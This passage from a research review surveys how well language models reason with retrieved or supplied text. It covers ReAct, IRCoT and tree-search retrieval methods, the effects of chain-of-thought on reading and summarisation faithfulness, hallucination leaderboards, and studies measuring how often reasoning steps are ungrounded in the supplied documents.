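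One test was HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more passages. The model received the questions without the passages. ReAct answered 27.4% of them correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought scored 56.3%.

The errors differed much more than the scores. The researchers read 200 HotpotQA traces, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The wrong answers divided as follows.

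| Cause of the wrong answer | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or steps | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Answer right but worded differently from the official one | 28% | 29% |

Access to Wikipedia eliminated invented information as a cause of failure in this sample, but ReAct's reasoning was worse, and it often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The figures are shares of 50 failures for each method, not rates across all questions. Among correct answers, 6% of ReAct's traces still contained invented information, compared with 14% for chain of thought.

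Combining the two sources gave the best scores. In one arrangement, the model took a self-consistency vote over 21 chains and turned to ReAct only if no answer won at least half the votes. The researchers treated disagreement between chains as a sign that the model's memory might not hold the answer. This arrangement scored 64.6% on FEVER. In the reverse arrangement, the model started with ReAct and fell back on voting if ReAct failed to finish. This did best on HotpotQA, at 35.1%.

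*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct succeeded on planning tasks, such as the household text game AlfWorld, because its worked examples closely resembled the test problems. It found that small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to claims about ReAct's planning, but it applies less to the HotpotQA result, where the benefit came from having Wikipedia's text in the prompt.

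*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) tied retrieval more closely to reasoning. Its method, IRCoT, uses each reasoning step as the next search query, so the model writes no separate search commands. For example, one question is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in, which the page on Lost Gravity does not mention. The program first retrieves paragraphs using the question, and the model writes one sentence identifying the maker as Mack Rides. The program then searches with that sentence and finds text about the company, which the question alone would probably not have turned up. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or after eight steps. In a second pass, a model writes a new chain of thought from all the paragraphs collected, up to 15 of them.

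With a version of GPT-3, IRCoT found more of the relevant paragraphs than a single search did on four datasets, by 11 to 23 percentage points. On three of them, answers improved by 7 to 13 points in F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On the fourth dataset, IIRC, retrieval improved by 21 points but the answers did not improve. GPT-3 did about as well on IIRC with no retrieval, so it had probably already learned the facts in training.

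Trivedi and colleagues also checked the reasoning steps for 40 questions from each dataset. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved the number of chains with a factual error on HotpotQA and cut it by 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop set. One question was which 1935 musical also starred the tap-dancing soloist of *My Feet Keep Dancing*. With no retrieval, GPT-3 named Eleanor Powell as the soloist, and everything after that was wrong. With IRCoT, it correctly named Fayard Nicholas and then found the musical. The result is about factuality, because the checkers judged whether each fact was true, not whether the retrieved paragraphs supported it. We would expect more true statements if the model was reading the paragraphs, but a correct fact from memory would also have passed.

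### Retrieval inside the tree

ReAct and IRCoT each follow a single path, so they can pursue an unhelpful search result for a long time. Later systems let a tree search choose between lines of enquiry. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-RAG*, made retrieval one of the moves in a Monte Carlo tree search. This kind of search estimates the worth of a move by playing it through to an answer several times. To choose what to try next, it uses a formula:

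UCT(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q̄(s, a) is the average reward so far for move *a* in state *s*. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, N(s, a) is the number of times it chose that move there, and C sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. A move can answer the question directly, add a reasoning step, split the question into subquestions or retrieve text. After a retrieval, the model assesses whether the text is relevant before continuing.

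Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with and without the retrieval moves. Retrieval raised accuracy from 32.3% to 53.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50.4% to 66.5% on a fact-checking set. On a set of complex web questions, accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 56.7%. Their main results for the same model are higher (64.6% on GPQA), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but outside text clearly improved accuracy a lot on two of the three tasks.

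In one example from Hu and colleagues' error analysis, the model had to identify the US president when the first man landed on the Moon. The search retrieved a document about Kennedy's 1962 speech and another about Nixon's telephone call to Neil Armstrong during the landing. The model reasoned that Kennedy had set the goal and was therefore president at the time. This step contradicted the retrieved text, which contained the correct answer, Nixon. Hu and colleagues also found that early retrieval mistakes could spread through the tree until wrong paths dominated the final vote.

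Newer systems apply the idea to long web research. In *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a branch is a query, a type of source or a hypothesis. The system can continue a branch, open another, or abandon one and return to an earlier point. In each round, the model rates the possible operations from 0 to 2 for value, uncertainty and risk, and the system picks the one with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. In one case, it dropped a branch in which it kept confusing prefectures with counties in Xinjiang. With GPT-5.2, the system scored 56.3 on a web-research benchmark, compared with 48.0 when it could only continue existing branches.

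*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also removed the fixed search rule. The program saves each intermediate state with a short summary, and the model reads the summaries and chooses which state to resume and what to do there. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 48.8% of a set of difficult research questions, compared with 41.5% for a trained ReAct-style agent. It also made 30 retrieval calls per attempt, while the ReAct-style agent made 5. The extra calls explain some of the advantage but not all of it, because a vote over five attempts by the ReAct-style agent used nearly as many calls and reached 44.0%.

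In this design, the model approves a final answer using its own summaries of the evidence rather than the documents themselves, so the approval step can't directly detect when a summary misstates a page. The main scores for all three systems also measure final answers, not how many steps the retrieved text supports.

### Search within a single trace

An outside program was necessary in 2023 because a prompted model rarely revisited its own steps. Researchers soon tried to remove the need for one. *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) had models write an entire search in one response, and got GPT-4 to do this with a general instruction at the start of the prompt. Other projects trained models on written-out searches, including the dead ends. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 can drop a step and try something else within a single trace.

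*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) recovers tree structures from such traces by having a model label what each thought does. In the paper's examples, a DeepSeek model backtracks repeatedly on a competition-mathematics problem but hardly branches on a GPQA science question. These are single examples, but they fit the pattern in the ToT experiments, where search helped most on puzzles with many dead ends and least on questions that depend on knowledge.

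Backtracking in a single reasoning trace differs from running a tree search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that traces often return to earlier points. It suggests that training may have included examples of search, but does not claim that the models carry out a search when they answer. A ToT program can leave an abandoned branch out of every later prompt, whereas abandoned text in a single trace stays in the model's input. A wrong date that the model recalled and then rejected can therefore still affect what it writes next.

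*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) develops prompted tree search further, and notes that existing versions take a preset number of steps, which can be too many or too few. For puzzles and mathematics, though, a reasoning model now does much of the outside program's work itself. Explicit trees seem most useful in long web research and software repair, where a single trace would fill up with old search results and failed attempts.

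Some models now also retrieve outside text while they reason. *Search-E1* (2026) describes a shift from prompted methods such as ReAct and IRCoT to training that teaches the model when and what to search for. In Search-R1, an influential example of this training, the search calls are part of the reasoning trace and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. If it is, a step that misreads a retrieved page earns the same reward as one that reads it correctly. Some newer training methods, such as VERITAS, also reward grounding.

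## Which tasks gain from step-by-step reasoning, and is reading a document one of them?

Step-by-step reasoning helps most with mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks. When a model reads a document, reasoning in steps tends to help if the model has to work something out from rules or figures in the text, but adds little if it only has to look up a fact. The evidence on summaries conflicts, and in some tests more reasoning made the summary less faithful to the text.

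### Most of the gains are in calculation

The broadest evidence on prompted chains of thought comes from *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts with prompts for a direct answer. Across the 1,218 comparisons in these papers, CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

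Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets. The largest gains were 66.9% on GSM8K and 41.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. There was little or no difference on commonsense questions or on a group of datasets that they label "reading comprehension". The label only partly fits, because the group consists of questions from a law-school admission test and two sets of school science questions that come without a passage to read.

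Chain-of-thought reasoning raised scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, but as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On the other questions, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning step by step.

StrategyQA was one exception, where scores improved significantly for 10 of the 14 models. Another was a test of legal argument, which gives the model a text to work from. In the published literature, it showed one of the larger gains outside mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues point out that this test also requires a lot of reasoning.

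### Why looking things up gains less

Sprague and colleagues divided symbolic problems into planning and execution to find out what step-by-step reasoning contributes. For a school word problem, planning meant writing a short Python program that set out the quantities and their relationships, and execution meant getting the answer from that program. In one version, the model answered as soon as it had written the plan. In another, it worked through the plan in steps, and in a third, ordinary software ran the plan.

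Working through a plan in steps helped more than just having the plan, which did not account for most of the gain. Software that carried out the plan usually did better still, and Sprague and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software. The benefit of working in steps fits the scratchpad explanation that written steps store intermediate results.

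In a hypothetical contract, each late payment adds 5% to everything owed so far. If someone asks when the contract takes effect, the date is already in the model's input, and copying it into a reasoning step adds nothing new. If they ask what a customer owes after four late payments, the model needs three intermediate totals that appear nowhere in the contract, so reasoning steps should help much more with this question.

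When a model recalls a fact without a document, it also has little to store. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that longer thinking did not reliably make most of 14 reasoning models more accurate at this kind of recall.

### Finding facts and combining them

Good models already find single facts in a document so reliably that step-by-step reasoning has little room to improve their performance. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 172 billion tokens. Roig works for Kamiwaza, a company that sells AI software. He used templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents, so every question has a known answer and ordinary software can score the responses without a model judge.

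With 32,000 tokens of documents in the input, 15 of the 35 models answered more than 90% of the single-document questions correctly. The best reached 98.2%.

Other questions required the model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents, or to follow a chain from one document to another. The strongest models did well (GLM 4.5 got 96.3%), but many weaker ones did not. Qwen3 14B scored 82.8% on single-document questions but 43.7% on these. Longer input made these questions harder for good models too. With 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B got 81.7% of the single-document questions right, but only 60.7% of those that combined documents.

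Counting and adding produce intermediate results, so step-by-step reasoning should help with them. But Roig did not compare the same model with and without thinking, so we can't tell from the study whether it does.

Sprague and colleagues found no overall benefit from CoT on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. They note that a StrategyQA question can have several steps without any of them being hard to carry out. The same may be true of MuSiQue, since the model often has only a name or two to carry forward. In IRCoT, the steps also served as search queries, but a model that doesn't search gets no such benefit.

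Roig also asked about people and things that the documents never mention, or about details missing from a particular document, where the right response is to decline. At 32,000 tokens, even with the best settings for each model, the median model made up an answer about 25% of the time and the best model did so 1.2% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, every model did so at least 10% of the time, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to almost 70%.

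This weakness had surprisingly little to do with skill at finding facts. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well on single-document questions (91.5% and 90.2%), but GLM fabricated 3.4% of its answers to the trick questions and Llama fabricated 49.5%. A test with questions only about facts in the document would not show this difference. Roig's documents are also fairly easy in one respect, because their facts are invented and the model has no remembered version to put in their place.

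### Working out what follows from rules

Deduction from stated rules is the kind of reading that most resembles mathematics. Sprague and colleagues found moderate gains from step-by-step reasoning on ContextHub, which gives logical rules in simple sentences, and on a set of murder mysteries in which the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. The mysteries also require some common sense, because the reader usually has to infer a suspect's motive.

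*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives models descriptions of small simulated worlds and asks questions about them. The worlds are gridworlds (maps of squares with doors, fires and floods), chess positions, and records of commands typed into a Linux computer. Software holds the complete state of each world, so it can check every answer, and any claim that is false in that world counts as a hallucination. Some questions ask what the model's input shows, such as whether an object is in a room. The benchmark's "causal" questions mostly ask what would happen next.

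For two Claude models in the gridworlds, thinking reduced errors about what the input showed but increased errors about what would follow. In chess, it reduced both kinds of error. The table gives error rates without thinking, then with it.

| Model | World | What the input shows | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gridworld | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gridworld | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
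| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chess | 33.3% → 10.7% | 49.0% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chess | 28.0% → 22.7% | 50.0% → 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Chess | 49.3% → 7.3% | 52.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Chess | 47.3% → 0.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a question about what is there by reading carefully, while simulating the future gives it more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. That may be right for the gridworlds, but it can't fully explain when reasoning helps, because predicting the result of a chess move is also simulation. On the Linux records, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking, with gains on every type of question.

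The difference may arise because chess and Linux are common in training data, whereas the gridworlds have their own mechanics. If so, extra reasoning would be riskiest with documents that set out unfamiliar rules, as many contracts do. But this is a guess based on two Claude models in one family of worlds, and results on the causal questions varied a lot. On one flooding level, Sonnet and Opus made no errors, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was wrong 43.3% of the time.

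Accurate written rules did not always help either. On another gridworld level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with a correct notice board in the scene and 28.4% of the time without one.

The size of the benefit from thinking is also uncertain, because models without thinking had only 256 tokens for their answers by default, while those with thinking had about 16,000 more for reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the two groups on the Linux records as an upper bound on the difference in ability.

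### Eight ways to prompt for a summary

Summarising is more about compressing a text than deriving conclusions from it, so it is not obvious how step-by-step reasoning would help. Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested whether it does in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*. They took 100 texts from each of eight datasets, which covered news stories, groups of related news stories, chat conversations, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, fiction, and tables from scientific papers. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, summarised them with a plain instruction and with eight prompting strategies.

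| Strategy | How the model produces the summary |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Follows step-by-step cues in the prompt |
| Citing | Links each sentence to supporting sentences in the source |
| Extracting first | Picks out key sentences, then writes with their help |
| Questions and answers | Writes and answers questions about the text first |
| Decomposition | Summarises the text in chunks and combines the results |
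| Planning | Notes the goal, style and main information first |
| Refining | Criticises its draft and revises it |
| Self-consistency | Writes several summaries, from which a model judge picks one |

Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, did the same work with only the plain instruction.

Yuan and Zhang scored the summaries for quality and for faithfulness. One of their quality measures, BERTScore, estimates how close a summary is in meaning to one written by a person. For faithfulness, they used AlignScore and SummaC, models that estimate how well the source supports the summary.

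Systems whose summaries were closer to the human ones, as measured by BERTScore, tended to be less faithful to the source, as measured by AlignScore (correlation −0.685, p = 0.014). Most of the prompting strategies had a BERTScore of 85 to 86 and an AlignScore of 60 to 62. The reasoning models had a lower BERTScore, 82 to 84, but were more faithful, and GPT-5 was the most faithful of all. The plain instruction to GPT-4.1 did well on both measures. With two example summaries added to the prompt, it did better on quality than the elaborate strategies.

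The correlation covers only 12 systems, which fall mostly into two clusters: GPT-4.1 with various prompts, and the reasoning models. It probably reflects the gap between those clusters more than a general rule about reasoning. "Quality" here also means similarity to a summary that a particular person wrote, so an excellent summary can score poorly because it differs from that one.

Human raters, who scored five of the systems, confirmed that GPT-5 was more faithful than extracting first, at least in that comparison. GPT-5 got the highest faithfulness score, 4.42 out of 5, and extracting first got the lowest, 3.98. A model judge found almost no difference among the five, scoring them all between 4.96 and 4.99, with extracting first slightly ahead of GPT-5.

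In one example of what can go wrong, a how-to guide advises cutting vegetables into pieces 2 to 3 inches long for cooking, and says that pieces to be eaten raw can be a little longer. With decomposition, GPT-4.1 summarised the guide in chunks, lost this condition when it combined them, and applied the 2-to-3-inch rule to every piece. The summary produced by extracting first left out the final cutting step. GPT-5 kept the condition, as did GPT-4.1 with the plain instruction.

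GPT-5 and the other reasoning models also stayed fairly close to the source's wording. That may explain part of their advantage, because a model that rewrites less of the text has fewer chances to distort it.

### More thinking, less faithful summaries

Yuan and Zhang then varied how much GPT-5 reasoned, from the minimal setting to the high one, on the how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. Faithfulness fell as the setting rose. AlignScore dropped the most and SummaC dropped less, while the quality scores stayed about the same. They call this over-thinking, in which the model fills gaps that the source does not really have.

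GPT-5 was the most faithful system, yet it became less faithful the more it reasoned. These results can both be true if its lead comes from something other than long reasoning, such as its training or its tendency to keep to the source's wording. The comparison with GPT-4.1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in many ways. The drop in faithfulness is better evidence about reasoning itself, because that test varied only GPT-5's reasoning setting.

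The result did not fully hold when Yuan and Zhang repeated the test with a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets the user set a budget of thinking tokens.

| Measure | Thinking budget | News | Scientific papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0 | 0.492 | 0.878 | 0.989 |
| AlignScore | 256 | 0.616 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| AlignScore | 1,024 | 0.528 | 0.747 | 0.987 |
| SummaC | 0 | 0.322 | 0.483 | 0.307 |
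| SummaC | 256 | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.294 |
| SummaC | 1,024 | 0.318 | 0.532 | 0.296 |

A little thinking scored best on AlignScore for all three datasets, and a lot of thinking scored clearly worse than none for scientific papers. But a lot of thinking scored highest on SummaC for those same papers. Both measures are meant to detect whether the source supports a summary, so at least one of them must be misleading here. Each setting also had only one run on each text.

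### The leaderboards

Public leaderboards cover more models, but they mostly compare one model with another. The best known is run by Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, with each summary no longer than 20% of the original. Its own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

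When Vectara introduced this version, reasoning models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Rates were higher for long articles and for technical ones.

Another vendor's blog post, CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), lists more recent Vectara hallucination rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since overtaken all three. CodingFleet also states that thinking makes hallucination two to three times as common in every model family. That is hard to reconcile with *HalluWorld*, where turning on thinking raised some error rates by about a quarter and cut others drastically.

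In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, models write long answers based on a supplied document, and model judges check whether the document supports them. At its launch the benchmark had 1,719 examples, and the top score was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2024). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) later made grounding one part of a wider test that also covers recall from memory, web search and understanding images. The overall scores reported in The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* were 68.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.8 for GPT-5. Because these scores average all four parts, they are a weak measure of how well a model keeps to a document.

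HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested 37 models and found that reasoning models, such as Claude 4 Opus with thinking, were better at avoiding hallucinations. But its ranking also counts factual errors, which are different from being unfaithful to a given text.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict comes from output length. Vectara marks each summary as a whole, so a single unsupported claim fails it, and a longer summary has more places for one. Yuan and Zhang's human raters judged GPT-5's summaries the most faithful but the least concise, with 3.17 out of 5 for conciseness. A model that writes this way could do well when people rate its overall faithfulness and badly under Vectara's marking. Vectara's 20% limit reduces the problem but doesn't make the lengths equal.

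Vectara's instructions also tell the model not to infer anything, whereas the definition in *GRACE* counts a valid inference from the text as grounded. A reasoning model that adds two figures from an article and reports the total breaks Vectara's rule, even though the article supports the sum. It is unclear whether the detector penalises such cases, but they would probably be more common in models trained to reason.

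The choice of scorer matters at least as much. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara's own researchers, describes limitations in current methods of detecting hallucinations and introduces a replacement called FaithJudge, a model judge given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. On its leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had lower hallucination rates than the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. FaithJudge also covers question answering and descriptions of data, so the scorer may not be the only reason for the change.

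Finally, the effect of thinking depends on what the model has to do with the text, even when the model and the scoring stay the same. On the Linux records in *HalluWorld*, thinking raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 86.4% to about 95%. But some questions had no answer in the record, and the model was supposed to recognise this. On those questions, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did worse at three of its four thinking settings than with no thinking.

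## How often do reasoning steps depart from the supplied text?

Models often write steps that the supplied text does not support, even when the prompt tells them to use only that text. In the most detailed study so far, people judged 29% to 49% of steps ungrounded, depending on the dataset. About half of the traces with an ungrounded step still ended in the right answer. The researchers chose traces that were hard to judge, so these are not the rates to expect with ordinary documents.

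### Explanations that fit the answer but not the text

Ye and Durrett (2022) made the first direct measurement soon after chain-of-thought prompting was introduced. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, they gave four models a text, a question and some solved examples with explanations. The models then wrote their own explanations, either before the answer (as in a chain of thought) or after it. One dataset consisted of short lists of invented facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", with a question such as who hangs out with a student. The second used HotpotQA questions with two relevant paragraphs and two misleading ones. In the third, E-SNLI, the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

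Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was grounded in the text and whether the answer followed from the explanation. They call the first "factuality", although it doesn't measure truth about the world, and the second consistency. One question asked how many chapters were in a manga that, according to the text, filled 24 volumes. The model's explanation used 64, which belonged to a different title in a misleading paragraph, and its answer was 64. That explanation was consistent but not grounded. Another explanation had the opposite fault. It correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then concluded that Atzerodt was older.

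The table gives results for two OpenAI models of the time.

| Model and dataset | Written first | Right answers | Grounded | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explanation | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Answer | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| InstructGPT, invented facts | Explanation | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, invented facts | Answer | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
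| text-davinci-002, invented facts | Explanation | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, invented facts | Answer | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

In four of the six rows, the explanations agreed with the answer more often than with the text. The gap is widest where InstructGPT answered before explaining on the invented facts. Once a model has given an answer, the easiest explanation to write is one that fits that answer, whether or not it fits the text.

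Writing an explanation did not always raise accuracy either. When InstructGPT wrote an explanation before answering, its average score rose from 54.8% to 58.5% on the invented facts and from 53.2% to 58.2% on HotpotQA, but fell from 56.8% to 41.8% on E-SNLI. The score of OPT, an open model, fell from 40.5% to 29.6% on the invented facts. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models, improved on all three datasets.

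On the invented facts, an ungrounded explanation usually came with a wrong answer, so Ye and Durrett used a program to check InstructGPT's five most likely answers and choose the first whose explanation used only sentences from the text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. This method requires text simple enough for software to match each sentence exactly, so it would not work on most real documents.

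### Wrong facts and wrong inferences

A step can fail because its facts have no support or because its conclusion doesn't follow. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, labelled the two failures separately in REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 chains of thought with 3,360 steps. One of their examples is a chain with the wrong population for Texas, which leads to the conclusion that Texas has more people than California. The conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the number in the chain.

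Annotators found that the evidence fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps, while 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. A factual step without full support appeared in 77.3% of the chains, and a logical error appeared in 18.5%.

The models behind the 43.8% figure were given no text, so it doesn't measure how well models keep to one. They answered from memory, and the researchers then retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs to check each factual step. A step could be marked unsupported because the search missed the right page. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true. A quarter of the questions also asked for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which Wikipedia rarely covers.

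The labelling was also difficult. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers set aside 18% of the chains because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on the label for at least one step.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, still separates facts from logic. It has separate categories for unsupported premises and invalid inferences, and another for later steps that reuse an earlier error.

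### Putting the documents in the prompt

Pham and colleagues built their benchmark for the case that REVEAL leaves out, in which the model is given the documents. They instructed every model to reason using only information from the supplied references and to cite them at the end of each step. A model that adds background knowledge therefore violates the instructions.

The questions came from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain multi-hop questions, each with several Wikipedia passages, some of them irrelevant. ReClor and LogiQA contain exam questions about the logic of a short passage. Many exam questions ask what new fact would weaken an argument, so their answers can't come from the passage alone. The researchers removed such questions from both datasets, and also removed very short passages from LogiQA. This eliminated 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA.

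Ten models, from 7-billion-parameter open ones to Gemini 3 Flash, wrote about 160,000 traces. Three model judges labelled every step as grounded or not, and were unanimous on 79.2% of the steps. For the test set, Pham and colleagues ranked the traces by how much the judges disagreed and selected hard ones from each of the ten models. Two human annotators labelled each trace independently, and a fifth person settled any differences. The test set has 437 traces with 2,044 labelled steps. The annotators' agreement was 0.82 on whether a step was grounded and 0.75 on the type of error (Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1). Agreement was much lower in REVEAL, but the two projects used different statistics, and REVEAL's annotators had to judge steps against whatever text the search retrieved.

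### Eight kinds of error

Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B describe what was wrong with more than 30,000 steps, without a preset list of errors. Software sorted the descriptions into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types. They got the same eight types when they repeated the whole process with a Gemma model writing the descriptions.

The first four types in the table come from the exam passages and the rest from the Wikipedia questions. The examples are shortened steps from the traces.

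| Error | What goes wrong | Text | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | The step turns a logical or causal relation around | A group must be united to influence legislation | Being unable to unite is necessary for political impact |
| Wrong argument reading | The step mistakes what the passage claims | An alliance of Britain, Russia, Austria and others fought Napoleon | Napoleon was part of the alliance |
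| Rule violation | The step breaks a stated condition | Berto does not go to Canada or the UK | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than the premises | Almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
| Groundedness violation | Nothing in the text supports the claim | No passage gives the place where the director Mario Bava died | He died in Rome, since his film is Italian and a passage mentions an embassy there |
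| Contradiction | The step opposes an explicit statement | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion | The step attaches a fact to the wrong thing | The Dutch term is "hogeschool" and the Finnish one is "ammattikorkeakoulu" | Both countries use "hogeschool" |
| Evidence neglect | The step calls information missing when it is there | The Circus Maximus dates from the Old Kingdom era | The references do not give a date |

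A hurried reader would miss some of these. One step only changes "almost all" to "every". The Borodino step quotes the passage accurately, including a phrase about how the Russian army "withstood" the battle, but uses it as proof of a Russian victory. The Bava step correctly states that the references don't give his place of death, but then includes a guess.

On the Wikipedia questions, groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors. On the exam questions, overreaching claims and misreadings of the argument each made up 34.4%. So when models err, they tend to add facts if the task is to collect them, and to misread an argument or claim more than it supports if the task is to follow one.

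### The rates, and why they run high

Annotators found that 49.0% of the steps were ungrounded on 2WikiMultihopQA, 44.0% on MuSiQue, 30.8% on ReClor and 29.4% on LogiQA. Pham and colleagues suggest that the rates are higher on the Wikipedia questions because a model can go wrong at each link between passages, while an exam passage has all its premises in one place. Length may also matter, since the median Wikipedia input had 1,562 words, compared with 128 for the median exam passage.

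Rates varied more between models than between datasets. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate, 16.1%, and GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had the highest, 58.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 30.8%. The three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8%, and the five with 7 to 14 billion averaged 43.7%.

None of these numbers is a rate for ordinary use, because the test set contains only traces that the judges disagreed about. Traces that copy the text correctly and traces with blatant fabrications were both unlikely to be included, because judges would tend to agree about them. Correct traces are presumably more common than blatant fabrications, so the true rates are presumably lower, but the test set can't show by how much.

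In a training experiment in the same paper, two model judges scored new traces that Qwen3-8B wrote before any extra training and counted about 78% of the steps as grounded. That leaves about 22% ungrounded, half the average rate for models of its size in the test set. At that rate, a trace of the usual four or five steps would contain about one ungrounded step. This is only a hint, because the labels came from models and not from people.

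### Right answers after bad steps

Of the test traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (51.6% on the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% on the exams). Ye and Durrett found a stronger link between bad steps and wrong answers in their tests with invented facts. The difference makes sense if models often use facts from training when their steps depart from the text. A model may well have learned where a football club plays, but it could not have learned an invented fact such as who Danielle's friends are.

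Pham and colleagues describe a case of exactly this kind. The question was which international airport serves the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. The passages named the team, IF Brommapojkarna, and Qwen3.5-27B added that it plays in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. That is true but not in the passages, so annotators marked the step ungrounded, and the model went on to give the right airport. (One passage calls another club a "Stockholm rival", which arguably implies the city. A grounded route to the answer was probably available.)

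In their other example, Qwen3-8B corrected itself. The passage stated the principle that it is fraud to sell an item as sound when you know it is defective. It then stated that a man called Wilton had committed fraud by praising a bicycle whose condition he knew very little about. The model first wrote that the case fitted the principle. In its next step, it wrote that knowing little about a bicycle is different from knowing it is defective, and it chose the right option.

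Self-correction of this sort seems to be common in long traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which earlier steps each later step builds on. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition mathematics problems, about 89% of the errors played no part in deriving the final answer. Often the model had switched to another strategy, or had checked the step and fixed it. These problems did not include a document, and models not trained to reason dropped fewer of their errors on them. A trace of four or five steps also leaves much less room for self-correction, so it probably explains only some of the right answers in the benchmark.

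The airport trace is a problem for anyone who wants to cite the document for where the club is based, because its claim about the location came from outside the document. The early mistake in the bicycle trace is harmless to anyone who reads to the end, because the trace ends with a correct reading of the passage.

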